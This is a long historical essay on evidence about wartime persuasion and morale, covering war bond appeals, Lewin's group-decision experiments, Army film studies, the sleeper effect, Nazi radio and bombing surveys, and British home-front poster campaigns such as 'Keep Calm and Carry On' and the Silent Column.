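One radio appeal seemed to show that a broadcast could persuade people to buy bonds without a volunteer visiting them. On 21 September 1943, during the third bond drive, the singer Kate Smith appealed for bonds on the CBS network at intervals from 8 a.m. until 2 a.m. the next day. Listeners telephoned in pledges worth about $39 million. For *Mass Persuasion* (1946), the sociologist Robert Merton, with Marjorie Fiske and Alberta Curtis, analysed what Smith had said, interviewed 100 listeners at length (75 who had pledged and 25 who had not) and polled nearly a thousand other people.

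About half of Smith's appeals concerned sacrifices by soldiers, other listeners and, by implication, Smith herself. She also made it very easy to respond. Listeners could telephone while an appeal still moved them, and many felt they were talking to Smith personally.

Listeners who thought Smith was sincere judged her largely by her actions. She kept going for eighteen hours and sounded tired, and they took the strain as proof that she meant what she said about sacrifice. Her reputation for patriotism and charity helped, as did her plain, motherly manner. Many of these listeners felt that advertisers and entertainers were always trying to manipulate them, and Smith seemed to be an exception.

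The interviews are good evidence of how the appeal felt to people who responded, but they cannot show how many extra bonds it sold. Some callers had already meant to buy bonds, and the broadcast gave them an occasion to do it. Others had sons in the forces and needed little persuading. Pledges also did not guarantee payment. Even if every caller paid in full, the $39 million pledged would be only about 2 per cent of what small purchasers put into the third drive.

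Merton was uneasy about the technique because it was effective. In his closing chapter, reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1954), he argued that anyone who measures persuasion only by how many people it moves will be pushed towards whatever works. Bond publicists knew that bonds helped to curb inflation, but they thought this argument was too cold and difficult to move a mass audience, so they appealed to the sacred and sentimental side of the war. Merton thought an appeal to emotion was legitimate if people also got the relevant facts, and manipulative if it replaced them. His worst example was the threat to soldiers' parents that they could ensure their sons' safe return only by buying bonds.

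Merton also thought that researchers were asking too narrow a question. They might correctly report what proportion of people a technique moved to act without examining what it did to those people's judgement. He thought a single campaign was unlikely to do much damage, but a society that lived with a constant flow of "'effective' half-truths" might lose the mutual trust on which it depended. The pledges and interviews could not test that prediction because they concerned one day of persuasion, and the effect he described would develop over years.

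### Why a drive can look more persuasive than it was

Seattle's open-air bond rallies raised far more money in 1943 than in 1942, probably because larger buyers had begun to make their purchases there. The results appear in a letter in Morgenthau's *Diary* from Anna Roosevelt Boettiger, the president's daughter and an editor at a Seattle newspaper. The city held 180 programmes in 1942 and raised $6.5 million, then held only 130 in 1943 and raised $51.5 million, or about eleven times as much per programme. Local organisers had good reason to credit their own efforts, but their speakers are unlikely to have become eleven times as persuasive in a year.

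British towns competed in similar savings weeks, and the accounting rules inflated their totals. During the later campaigns, according to the Bank of England's wartime history, a town could count marked subscriptions that arrived up to seven days before its week opened and two days after it closed. In the United States, events also inflated the totals. Time reported that D-Day spurred individuals to buy bonds during the Fifth War Loan, but that sales then lagged almost everywhere.

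Payroll deduction also makes it hard to tell how much an appeal achieved. A worker signs a form once, and the money then goes into bonds every payday unless the worker acts to stop it. At one shop in La Crosse, 16.63 per cent of the payroll was going into bonds by April 1945. Most of that money would have come in that month even without a broadcast appeal.

Suppose that a factory town has a quota of $30,000 for a one-month drive. It raises $32,500, and the local committee gives the credit to a radio appeal. The money actually came from five sources:

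| Source of the money | Amount | Amount without the radio appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 600 workers with a regular payroll deduction of $25 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 100 people who spend $50 now, to meet the drive's deadline, instead of next month | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 100 workers who spend $50 because the foreman has a list of who has signed | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A bank that wants the town to reach its quota | $5,000 | $5,000 |
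| 50 listeners who spend $50 because of the appeal | $2,500 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$32,500** | **$30,000** |

The appeal raised $2,500, less than 8 per cent of the total. The foreman's list raised twice as much, but through pressure, and some reluctant signers will cash in their bonds as soon as they can. The deadline only brought forward $5,000 of next month's sales. A committee that compared the drive with an ordinary month would notice none of this. It would need a control group, such as a similar town that had the same payroll scheme, foremen and bank but did not hear the appeal.

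### Lectures and group decisions

Kurt Lewin, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, did set up comparisons. He studied food because wartime shortages made the government want people to eat things they disliked. Interviews with 107 housewives showed that wives controlled almost every way food reached the family table, including shopping and home canning. He called the person with this control a "gatekeeper" and concluded that she was the one to persuade.

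Lewin's *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943) reports an attempt to get women to serve kidneys, brains and hearts, which many of them found disgusting or thought fit only for the poor. The researchers used six Red Cross home-nursing classes of 13 to 17 women, two from each of three economic levels. One class at each level heard a lecture in which a nutritionist connected diet with the war effort, explained the vitamins and minerals with charts, described how to deal with the smell and texture, and handed out recipes.

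In the other three classes, a discussion leader, Alex Bavelas, asked the women whether they thought housewives like themselves could be persuaded to use these meats. The women raised their objections, and the nutritionist then answered them briefly and gave out the same recipes. At the end, each woman voted on whether she herself would try one of the meats at home in the coming week. Both kinds of meeting lasted about half an hour.

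Interviewers visited the women at home seven days later:

| | Lecture | Group decision |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the results | 41 | 44 |
| Served at least one of the meats | 10% | 52% |
| Served one they had never served before | 3% | 32% |

Among women who had never served any of the three meats, 4 of the 14 in the decision groups tried one, and none of the 11 in the lecture groups did.

The gap is too wide to be explained by a few women happening to be in one group rather than the other, but its cause is unclear. The decision groups had an extra, highly experienced leader. They also counted who had served the meats before, took a vote and talked about how to tell whether they had carried out their decision. Any of these could have made the difference without the discussion. There were only three classes of each kind, so one lively class could have greatly affected the result. The evidence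 also came from what the women told an interviewer, and a woman who had voted to cook kidneys might not have wanted to admit that she hadn't cooked them.

Another discrepancy is that the summary mentions about 120 women but the table covers only 85. The lecture still looks less effective than the decision groups, because even if all 35 missing women had been in those groups and none had served the meat, the rate there would have been 23 out of 79, or 29 per cent.

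Edith Bennett's *Discussion, Decision, Commitment, and Consensus in "Group Decision"* (1955) tested the parts of the procedure separately, using University of Michigan students who were invited to volunteer for psychological research. Discussion worked no better than a lecture, and a public show of hands worked no better than a private decision. Asking students to decide did help, as did their belief that most of the group had decided the same way. Discussion may still have been useful in Iowa for dealing with objections, since people there, unlike Bennett's students, were asked to cook food they found repulsive.

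Group decisions can motivate people less when the group is divided, as an experiment with bread shows. Ben Willerman, one of Lewin's colleagues, matched eight student dormitories in pairs. One dormitory in each pair chose how much more whole wheat bread to eat for a week, and a letter asked the other to meet the same target. The dormitories that chose targets of 66 and 90 per cent reached them, while their partners did not. Students in three of the four deciding dormitories were also more eager to succeed, whether or not they liked the bread. The fourth settled on 100 per cent by a small majority after a bitter argument. More than half its students disliked the proposal, and they were less eager to succeed than those in any dormitory that had received a request.

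The consumption figures are patchy. Members of one enthusiastic dormitory told their waiter to put out only a few slices of white bread, which pleased them but meant that their consumption could not be measured properly.

### Diphtheria immunisation in Britain

Britain's campaign against diphtheria changed behaviour on a far larger scale. The disease, a bacterial infection that can block a child's throat and damage the heart, killed about 2,500 people in England and Wales in 1940, according to official returns. An effective vaccine had existed since the 1920s, and several North American cities had used it widely, but few British children had received it before the war.

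From late 1940 the Ministry of Health supplied the vaccine free to local authorities. The government then used posters, press advertisements, films and broadcasts to urge parents to have their children vaccinated. By the end of the war more than half of all children had been immunised. Deaths rose slightly in 1941, to just over 2,600, then fell to around 700 in 1945.

The vaccine almost certainly caused much of that fall. Diphtheria also rises and falls without vaccination, but large epidemics broke out in the occupied Netherlands and Norway during the same years. The effect of the publicity is much harder to determine, because free vaccine, local clinics and national advertising all arrived at about the same time. Local authorities also held sessions in schools and welfare centres, sent out consent forms and had health visitors speak to mothers at home. A parent who signed the form may have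 been responding to a poster, to the health visitor or to the convenience of vaccination at school.

Uptake varied widely between local authorities, even though the national publicity was much the same everywhere. Most of that variation must be due to local organisation or differences between families. The posters could still have raised uptake by a similar amount in every town, which a comparison between towns would not detect. To measure their effect, the Ministry would have had to open clinics everywhere and leave some areas without the advertising.

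In practice the two were hard to separate. One of the best-known posters for parents carried the message that diphtheria costs lives and "immunisation costs nothing". The second point was useful to parents, and it was true only because the government had paid for the vaccine.

### What the effective campaigns had in common

All of these campaigns asked for a specific act. Parents had to take a child to a clinic, and Lewin's housewives had to cook one of three meats within a week. The campaigns look successful partly because their results could be counted, unlike those of appeals for cheerfulness or unity. But Cartwright's explanation is also plausible: a person who already agrees with the cause still needs to know what to do next.

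The campaigns that changed behaviour also made it easy to act. Payroll deduction, telephone pledges and immunisation sessions at school all reduced the effort required, and payroll deduction could keep people saving for years after a single decision. Of the recurring features, ease has the least to do with persuasion. A government that wants people to save or immunise their children may achieve more by improving a form or opening a nearer clinic than by improving its arguments.

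The evidence for asking in person comes from the bond surveys, which could not rule out that volunteers had approached the people most likely to buy. Alan Gerber and Donald Green avoided this problem in a voting experiment, reported in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000). They randomly chose which of about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, would receive a visit before the 1998 election. Visits raised turnout by roughly 9 percentage points among the people whom canvassers reached, and letters had a much smaller effect. Voting costs nothing, so the figure does not apply directly to bonds, but it makes Cartwright's finding easier to believe.

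The evidence that public commitment helps is weaker. The women in Lewin's study voted in front of their classmates, and bond buyers often signed up in front of their peers, but Bennett found that a private decision worked as well as a public one. People seem to need a reason to make up their minds and some sign that others have done the same. Making each person's choice visible adds the fear of being seen to refuse, which can raise a campaign's total, as it did in the Liberty Bond drives of the First World War.

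## Did official films and broadcasts sustain morale, or did events and living conditions?

Wartime officials often had little evidence beyond audience size for judging whether a film had made people more determined. But the US Army had millions of draftees under its control, so it could show a film to some of them, keep it from others and question both groups afterwards.

### What "The Battle of Britain" taught American recruits

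Early in 1942 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra to make films telling draftees why they were fighting. Capra made a series of seven, *Why We Fight*, each about 50 minutes long. Army psychologists measured the effects of four, and three of the team, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, describe the test of "The Battle of Britain", a film about the German air attack of 1940 and its defeat.

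The test involved 4,200 men, half of whom saw the film. At two camps, 3,000 men filled in questionnaires before and after the showing, and another 1,200 answered only afterwards. The researchers paired companies that were similar in age, region of birth and Army test scores, then assigned whole companies to see the film or not. They told the men that the questionnaire was a general opinion survey and kept officers out of the room. To explain why the men had to answer twice, they printed "REVISED" in large type on the second form.

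About a week after the showing, the two groups gave these answers:

| Answer | Did not see the film | Saw the film |
|---|---|---|
| British planes survived on the ground because the RAF scattered them around the airfields | 21% | 78% |
| The heavy bombing was an attempt to invade and conquer England | 43% | 58% |
| The Nazis would have succeeded but for determined British resistance | 48% | 70% |
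| Unconditional surrender is important | 60% | 62% |
| I would rather join the fighting overseas than serve in the United States | 38% | 41% |

The film taught facts very well and changed how many men interpreted the battle, but it had much less effect on their general opinion of the British. Men who had seen it were only 7 percentage points more likely to think Britain was doing all it could to win, and the gaps on similar questions were smaller. Lowery and De Fleur treat all these gaps as negligible, although by their own rule a gap of 6 points is enough to rule out chance.

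The gap was 3 points on willingness to fight, which the Army most wanted to improve. Lowery and De Fleur overstate this result when they conclude that the film had no effect at all. If about 1,000 men in each group answered the question, chance could shift the gap by about 4 points either way, so the true effect could have been as large as 7 points or slightly negative. The real margin of error was probably wider, because men in the same company shared sergeants, rumours and living quarters. But the other three films produced the same pattern, so a large effect is unlikely. The Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book, wrote more accurately in its 1949 summary that the films had "little or no effect on motivations".

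About 65 per cent of the men thought the film gave a true picture, and another 33 per cent thought it was essentially true but one-sided at times. Hovland's team suspected that newspapers and newsreels had already given recruits any general attitudes the film could teach, whereas few of them had known where the RAF parked its planes. Willingness to fight also depends on family, fear of death and what other people expect, so a draftee could learn that British pilots had won his country time to prepare and still prefer to serve in the United States.

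Even the question about going overseas measured only what men wrote on a form. The researchers did not compare how the two groups later behaved in combat, which would have been the real test of morale.

### One side of the argument or both?

By early 1945 the Army worried that its soldiers expected an easy end to the war against Japan. Hovland's team used this problem to test whether a persuader should mention the other side's arguments, a question that had divided the makers of Army programmes.

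They prepared two radio talks, both concluding that the war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided talk ran for 15 minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles and the large Japanese army that the Americans had not yet fought. The two-sided talk added four minutes on American advantages and Japanese weaknesses, such as Japan's shipping losses, but still spent most of its time on the reasons to expect a long war.

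The results, in a chapter reprinted in Schramm's collection, come from 625 men in 24 platoons. Eight platoons heard one talk, eight heard the other, and eight heard neither. The men estimated the length of the war about a week before the talk and again right after it. For each group, the researchers took the percentage of men who had lengthened their estimate by at least six months and subtracted the percentage who had shortened it. They then subtracted the result for the men who heard no talk from the result for each group that heard one.

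| Group | Effect of one-sided talk | Effect of two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected less than two more years of war | 36 points | 48 points |
| Had expected two years or more | 52 points | 23 points |
| Had not finished high school | 46 points | 31 points |
| Had finished high school | 35 points | 49 points |

The two talks did about equally well across the whole audience. About three in four men had expected a short war, so the average effect was roughly 0.75 × 36 + 0.25 × 52 = 40 points for the one-sided talk and 0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 23 = 42 points for the two-sided one. In an evenly divided audience, the same figures would give 44 points for the one-sided talk and about 36 for the two-sided one. A persuader therefore has to know what the audience already thinks before choosing which talk to give.

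Hovland's team had expected something like this. A listener who disagrees may spend the talk rehearsing his objections, and he has less reason to do so if the speaker addresses them. A listener who already agrees may hear objections that had never occurred to him. The most extreme result was among men without a high school diploma who had already expected a long war. The one-sided talk had an effect of 64 points on them, and the two-sided talk had an effect of −3. Hovland's team calculated that a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But there were probably fewer than 30 such men in each group, and the comparison was one of several.

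The two-sided talk also left out whether the Soviet Union would join the war against Japan, which the Army could not discuss. Less than a week before the broadcasts, the Soviet Union had announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan. The omission occurred to 23 per cent of those who heard the two-sided talk and 13 per cent of those who heard the one-sided talk. Among optimists who were counting on Soviet help, 37 per cent of those who heard the two-sided talk thought it had done a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53 per cent for the one-sided talk. People seem to judge a speaker who claims to cover everything by a stricter standard than one who is plainly arguing a case.

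Japan surrendered about three months after Germany. The Army was not lying, since most military experts had believed its two-year forecast, but the men who resisted its argument had the better estimate. This kind of experiment measures success by how far people move towards the speaker's opinion, whether or not that opinion is correct.

### Did the films work better later?

A week may be too soon to judge a film's effect. Hovland's team also questioned 500 men, half of whom had seen "The Battle of Britain", nine weeks after their camp was due to show it. Those who had seen it remembered about half as many of its facts as viewers questioned after one week. Yet on more than half of the 15 opinion questions, the film's effect was larger at nine weeks than at one. The researchers called this the sleeper effect.

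Their best-known explanation was that people forget who told them something sooner than they forget what it was. A soldier might discount a film because the Army made it, then later remember the argument but not the reason for doubting it. This explanation does not fit the original audience well, since almost everyone had trusted the film. But about a quarter wrote that it was meant to raise their morale or fighting spirit, so some may have been wary of it.

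Hovland and Walter Weiss tested the idea on Yale students in 1951. They gave the students articles and varied the supposed source. For an article on whether anyone could build an atomic submarine, they named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* as the source. Trusted sources persuaded more students at first, but a month later they had lost some of their influence, while distrusted sources had kept theirs or gained a little. The students could still name the sources, so Hovland and Weiss suggested that people remember the source but stop connecting it with the argument.

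Other researchers struggled to repeat the result. Many found that the influence of trusted and distrusted sources became more alike over time, but that can happen just because the trusted source's influence fades. A true sleeper effect requires the distrusted message to become more persuasive than it was at first. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald looked for such a rise in seven tests with 656 people, published in 1974, and did not find it.

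Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues ran 17 more experiments for *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (1988), and most of the 29 tests in them also failed to produce the effect. They eventually obtained it when people noted the main arguments, learned only afterwards that the source was unreliable, and then immediately rated how much they trusted the source. They proposed that the message and the warning have opposing effects, and that the warning's effect fades faster.

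Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the experiments and found an average delayed gain of about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to above about 53 per cent of it. The typical study had only 27 people in the condition that mattered, far too few to detect so small a change, which helps explain decades of contradictory results. The gain was larger when the arguments were strong and the warning came after them. But a wartime audience usually knew a film was official before it started, so a ministry whose film appears to have failed has little reason to expect it to work later.

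### Radio and schools in Germany

An Army recruit saw less than an hour of film, whereas Germans heard official broadcasts for years. Radio reception varied from place to place for reasons that had little to do with politics, and Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used this variation as a natural experiment in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*.

While the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy before Hitler, broadcast pro-government political news on the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio access. Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933 and took over broadcasting before the last competitive election on 5 March. Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their study that one month of Nazi control fully undid the effect of the earlier broadcasts.

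The reversal is the best reason to believe that radio made the difference. Places with good reception might have been richer or more urban, but those differences did not change in a month. But other things did change in February 1933. Nazi stormtroopers attacked their opponents, and the government banned opposition newspapers and meetings. If the intimidation was worse in places with good reception, some of radio's apparent effect would actually be the effect of intimidation.

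Adena and colleagues found that once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them recruit party members and led ordinary people to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. These are actions, so they are stronger evidence than answers to a questionnaire. The broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been low. A national average would have concealed this difference.

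Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found a similar pattern in schooling, and it lasted for half a century. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), they used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which about 5,300 Germans gave their views of Jews. People who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. Among them, the share holding extreme views across a range of questions was two to three times that in the whole population. The increase was greatest among people from districts where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914.

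Age alone cannot easily explain this, because people born before the Nazi generation were older still and less hostile. But few of them were alive to answer by 1996, and the survivors may not have been typical. The study also cannot separate the effect of schooling from other influences, because the same children belonged to the Hitler Youth, heard the same radio as their parents and lived through the war and the defeat. Younger Germans may also have learned to hide opinions that their elders stated openly. The surveys do suggest that years of teaching from childhood, with no competing views allowed, can have a lasting effect that a single film does not. But that effect was hatred of a minority, which is different from willingness to work or fight.

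### Why German soldiers fought on

In *Propaganda and combat motivation*, Barber and Miller (2019) combined German soldiers' service records with estimates of how well people in their home districts could receive Nazi radio. They found that soldiers with more potential exposure were more likely to win decorations for valour, even after accounting for social background, features of the home district such as how urban it was, and signs of how much combat each man had seen.

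People who could have heard the broadcasts did not necessarily listen to them. Medals are also an imperfect measure of courage, because an officer had to notice the act and recommend the man, and he may have favored enthusiastic Nazis. Still, the finding is some evidence against the view that propaganda had nothing to do with how Germans fought.

The classic statement of that view is Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz's *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948). Both men had worked in Allied psychological warfare. They asked why most German units kept fighting in the west long after the war was obviously lost, and drew on interrogations and opinion polls of German prisoners, captured documents and reports from the front.

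Shils and Janowitz argued that German soldiers kept fighting mainly because of the small group of men with whom they ate, slept and fought. A soldier usually went on fighting as long as his squad held together, gave him affection and respect, and had a leader he trusted. Men deserted or gave up more readily when they had never fitted into a group, or when a retreat scattered them and they had to think about their own survival. Shils and Janowitz also thought that a committed Nazi minority, perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of enlisted men, helped to hold units together. Political argument mattered little to the rest, and Allied leaflets attacking Nazi ideology made little impression on them. Similarly, according to EBSCO's summary of the US Army's surveys of its own troops, a soldier's loyalty to his immediate unit mattered much more than hatred of the enemy or belief in ideals such as democracy.

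German prisoners had an obvious reason to tell Allied interrogators that they had fought for their friends and not for Hitler. But until the last months of the war, a majority in most of the polls still said they trusted Hitler, so not all prisoners were being cautious. Shils and Janowitz attributed this trust more to dependence on a protecting leader than to agreement with his programme, but the polls alone could not test that interpretation.

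The historian Omer Bartov raised a different objection in *Hitler's Army* (1991). On the Eastern Front, where most of the German army fought, casualties were so heavy that a squad rarely lasted long enough for its members to become close. Bartov attributed the men's willingness to keep fighting to years of indoctrination and to savage discipline. German military courts had at least 15,000 soldiers executed in the Second World War, compared with 48 in the First. His argument limits how far anyone can generalise from prisoners taken in the west, though it is hard to tell whether a soldier stayed at his post because he believed in the cause or because he feared being executed for desertion.

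### What bombed civilians told the Bombing Survey

German civilians had no squad to support them, and from 1942 they endured heavy bombing of their cities. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, set up in 1944 to find out what the bombing had achieved, included a Morale Division under Rensis Likert, who had earlier run the war bond surveys. In the summer of 1945, its interviewers questioned about 3,700 civilians in western Germany. They asked general questions about life during the war before mentioning bombing, to avoid suggesting the answer. About nine in ten people named the bombing as the hardest thing for civilians to bear.

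*The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) compared towns that had received different weights of bombs. People in bombed towns were more tired of the war and more willing to surrender than people in unbombed towns. But morale was only slightly worse in the most heavily bombed towns than in moderately bombed ones, so additional bombing apparently had a diminishing effect.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The Allies bombed industrial cities most heavily, and enthusiasm for the Nazis had been lower in many of them to begin with. People who could not stand the raids also tended to leave, which would make the worst-hit towns look calmer than they had been.

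Low morale did not stop Germans from working. The Survey's *Summary Report* on the European war (1945) said that they had lost faith in victory, in their leaders and in official propaganda. Kirwin's thesis on that propaganda also describes people turning to rumours, foreign radio and soldiers' accounts after Stalingrad. Absenteeism rose and productivity fell somewhat late in the war, but "by and large, workers continued to work". Armaments output peaked in the summer of 1944, when the bombing was already very heavy.

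By Home Intelligence's definition, which was based on conduct, German morale held up much better than German opinion. But Germans had reasons to keep working besides support for the regime. Workers needed wages and ration cards, bombed-out families depended on the authorities for food and shelter, and anyone who organised a protest risked arrest by the Gestapo. By 1944 foreigners, many of them forced labourers, made up roughly a quarter of the workforce, and their output is no evidence of loyalty. A definition based on conduct cannot distinguish willing effort from effort under threat, so it works best where people are free to stop working.

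In Japan the Survey interviewed about 3,000 civilians at the end of 1945. It asked when they had first come to doubt that Japan would win, and published these proportions in its *Summary Report* on the Pacific war (1946):

| Date | Share who by then doubted victory |
|---|---|
| June 1944 | 2% |
| December 1944 | 10% |
| March 1945 | 19% |
| June 1945 | 46% |
| Just before the surrender | 68% |

More than half of the doubters gave air attack as the main reason, and a third gave military defeats. Sixty-four per cent of the respondents said they had reached a point where they personally could not go on with the war. Most of them blamed the bombing, a quarter blamed shortages of food and other goods, and fewer than a tenth blamed defeats at the front. People seem to have drawn conclusions about the war from the news as well as from the raids, but it was mostly hardship that exhausted them.

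Behavior changed more in Japan than it had in Germany. About 8.5 million people left the cities, and absenteeism rose. Yet the United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that habits of obedience, backed by the police, kept the population under control until the end of the war.

All of these respondents were talking to the victors. Germans had reason to hide any enthusiasm for Hitler and to claim that they had wanted peace for years. Japanese respondents were recalling when their doubts began, after a defeat that had made doubt look sensible. The interviewers' employer also had an interest in the result, since American airmen wanted evidence that bombing had been worthwhile. These biases probably exaggerated how early and how widely morale had fallen. They would have affected the comparison between towns less, because people in Hamburg and in an undamaged market town had the same reasons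 to please an American.

### Food, sleep and somewhere safe

In October 1941, a review by the Ministry of Information's Home Intelligence division ranked material conditions above beliefs as influences on morale because its author considered most British people "practical and unimaginative". That is a poor argument, but the review's observations about bombed towns are more useful.

Hot food mattered greatly after a raid, when gas and electricity might be off. The author thought starvation, particularly of children, would probably be a breaking point. Sleep was less of a problem than officials might have feared. Londoners who had resolved to stay awake through every raid eventually slept through them because they were tired and had grown used to the noise.

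The review's most original idea was the "secure base". Someone who fought fires by night needed to spend time off in a place that felt safe, or they went back weaker and less determined. London and other large cities always had districts that the bombers had missed, but a medium-sized provincial town did not. When raids came there on successive nights, each did more harm to morale than the one before, so the effect grew "in geometric rather than arithmetic progression". The author gave no figures. By contrast, the Bombing Survey found that extra bombing in Germany did progressively less, although it compared totals over several years, not raids on consecutive nights.

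A secure base could be a billet outside the town or a shelter, provided that the person believed it was safe. Because that belief was as necessary as the physical protection, the review's division between material and mental factors was less clear than it looked. Belief in equal sacrifice also depended on real events. The review credited it chiefly to bombs and income tax, which affected both rich and poor. It also warned that servicemen's dependants were now the poorest people in industrial districts, where wages had risen quickly, and that the public had noticed. A better allowance would have addressed that grievance more directly than a film about national unity.

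In February 1942 a follow-up paper from the Ministry of Information considered whether propaganda could create a sense of urgency. Defeats in the Far East had not created one, perhaps because they seemed so remote to people. Earlier attempts to create urgency by propaganda alone, such as the campaigns to make people carry gas masks, had failed. Real effort had followed the "Going to it" campaign, but that campaign came just after British troops escaped from Dunkirk and France fell. The division admitted that it could not tell how much of the effort the propaganda had caused.

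Factory output provides firmer evidence that conditions mattered. Production rose after the fall of France, then declined as long hours and seven-day weeks wore people out. When managers shortened hours and allowed holidays, it rose again, sometimes short of its peak but well above its level before the emergency. The workers already believed the emergency was real, and exhortation could not replace the rest they needed.

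### The "myth of the Blitz"

The best-known case of high morale under attack is the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities from September 1940 to May 1941, which killed more than 40,000 civilians. Before the war, a group of psychiatrists had warned the government to expect three or four million cases of panic and other mental breakdown. The mass breakdown they predicted did not happen. In the official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), Richard Titmuss found no great rise in mental illness and argued that most people had adapted.

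Later writers thought the story had become too comfortable. In *Living Through the Blitz* (1976), Tom Harrisson went back to the Mass-Observation reports he had helped to collect. They described terror and helplessness in Coventry after the raid of November 1940, and officials who could not cope. Other historians documented looting, antisemitic rumours in the shelters and anger in the East End that the rich were much better protected. In several provincial towns, thousands of people walked into the countryside every evening to sleep.

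Angus Calder's *The Myth of the Blitz* (1991) uses "myth" to mean a simplified heroic story rather than a lie. Newspapers, broadcasters and film-makers began telling this story while the bombs were still falling. One of its sources was *London Can Take It!* (1940), which Humphrey Jennings co-directed for the government. Calder thought that frightened people learned from such stories how Londoners were supposed to behave, and that many then behaved that way. If he was right, propaganda helped to sustain morale by giving people a part to play. Nobody can now test this, because no comparable city went through similar bombing without hearing the story. In 1941 Home Intelligence had noticed a similar pride in people who boasted that their town's blitz had been worse than anyone else's, but it thought they had developed this pride on their own.

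Robert Mackay, in *Half the Battle* (2002), accepted much of the unflattering evidence and still concluded that morale had held. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as poor morale. Officials at the time often took the nightly walk out of town as a sign that morale had collapsed, but many of the walkers were back at work in the morning. They had found for themselves the secure base that the authorities had failed to provide.

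A team led by the scientists Solly Zuckerman and J.D. Bernal studied the effects of air raids on Hull and Birmingham for the government. It reported in April 1942 that neither city showed any breakdown of morale and that lost production came mainly from physical damage. A few days earlier, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had cited the unfinished study to argue the opposite. He told Churchill that losing a home damaged morale more than almost anything else, so bombing German houses should break the residents' spirit.

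## Which efforts backfired, and why?

British officials overestimated how much bombing would damage their own public's morale, and later made the same mistake about German morale. In 1939 the Ministry of Information's planners designed their first posters for people with shattered nerves who doubted that Britain could win. The posters went up even though the heavy raids the planners expected did not come for another year.

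### "Your Courage" and the missing air raids

A.P. Waterfield, the civil servant planning the Ministry, wanted a "rallying war-cry" and suggested "Your Courage, Your Cheerfulness, Your Resolution Will Bring Us Victory". In September 1939 the Ministry displayed the slogan across the country in white letters on red. *The Planning, Design and Reception of British Home Front Propaganda Posters* (Lewis, 2004) reports that on 26 September the Ministry asked Mass-Observation to find out why people disliked the red posters. Five days later the Ministry said it could no longer use outside agencies, and Mass-Observation finished the study unpaid.

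Many people seemed to take "your" in the "Your Courage" poster to mean civilians and "us" to mean the government, so they read it as a request to be brave for somebody else's benefit. It was the second most remembered slogan in a Mass-Observation survey, which would have looked like success to a ministry that measured only recall, but nearly all the comments on it were disparaging. A companion poster, "Freedom is in Peril", was too abstract to have much appeal.

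*The Times* attacked the posters as "egregious and unnecessary exhortations", and MPs asked what they had cost. The Ministry scrapped the commercial campaign after four weeks, according to Henry Irving's *Keep Calm and Carry On* (2014). Irving also shows that a Treasury official had feared people would resent having the companion poster "Keep Calm and Carry On" "crammed down their throats", and that Waterfield had thought it might annoy them by seeming to doubt their nerves. The Ministry printed about 2.45 million copies of that poster, never officially issued it, and began pulping them in 1940. The poster became famous only this century, so its fame is no evidence that it would have calmed anyone during the war.

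Bad timing may explain the poster's failure as well as bad wording does. A brigadier asked in a letter to *The Times* whether it was wise to call on people's courage before they needed it. A year later, with bombs falling, the trade paper *Advertiser's Weekly* said the nation had now reached the point the poster described. The critics also had their own motives, since newspapers were quarrelling with the Ministry over censorship and Mass-Observation wanted to show that the government needed its research. But the complaint about "your" and "us" did not depend on air raids, and the Ministry could have found the problem by showing the poster to a few dozen people first.

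### The Silent Column

The Ministry's early campaigns against careless talk were better received. In February 1940 it distributed more than two million posters, about a third of them by the cartoonist Fougasse, who drew Hitler and Göring eavesdropping on gossips. Jo Fox writes in *Careless Talk* (2012) that Churchill ordered stronger publicity that summer, after General Ismay reported that rumours had badly damaged morale during the Dunkirk evacuation. The Ministry had already concluded that the public wanted "not so much words of comfort as words of command".

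On 11 July the minister, Duff Cooper, launched the new campaign in a broadcast. Advertisements invited people to join "Britain's Silent Column", keep what they knew to themselves "and make others do the same". They caricatured offenders such as Miss Leaky Mouth and Mr Glumpot, and advised anyone who overheard careless talk to start writing it down on an old envelope. The campaign treated gloom as an offence alongside leaking secrets, while courts were punishing people for defeatist remarks.

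The Ministry of Information had a warning on 1 July, when its daily morale report noted resentment in the south-east at talk of "shiver sisters and chatterbugs" by Harold Nicolson, Cooper's junior minister. By 17 July, six days after the launch, it was recording complaints that the Silent Column spread suspicion and stifled criticism. Home Intelligence thought that people were trying to obey the campaign and that the effort was making them depressed and suspicious, though the effect was not yet widespread.

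Others began to defend the behaviour the government was attacking. In the Ministry of Information's report of 20 July, one person agreed that rumour was bad but said, "I find myself defending it now that people are being prosecuted". Another remarked that the Gestapo had arrived. Two days later the Ministry quoted a reply to the official reassurance: "We're not jittery; I suppose they are". Londoners complained that the policy was turning them into "a nation of spies", and the London report judged that the harm was too deep to repair quickly.

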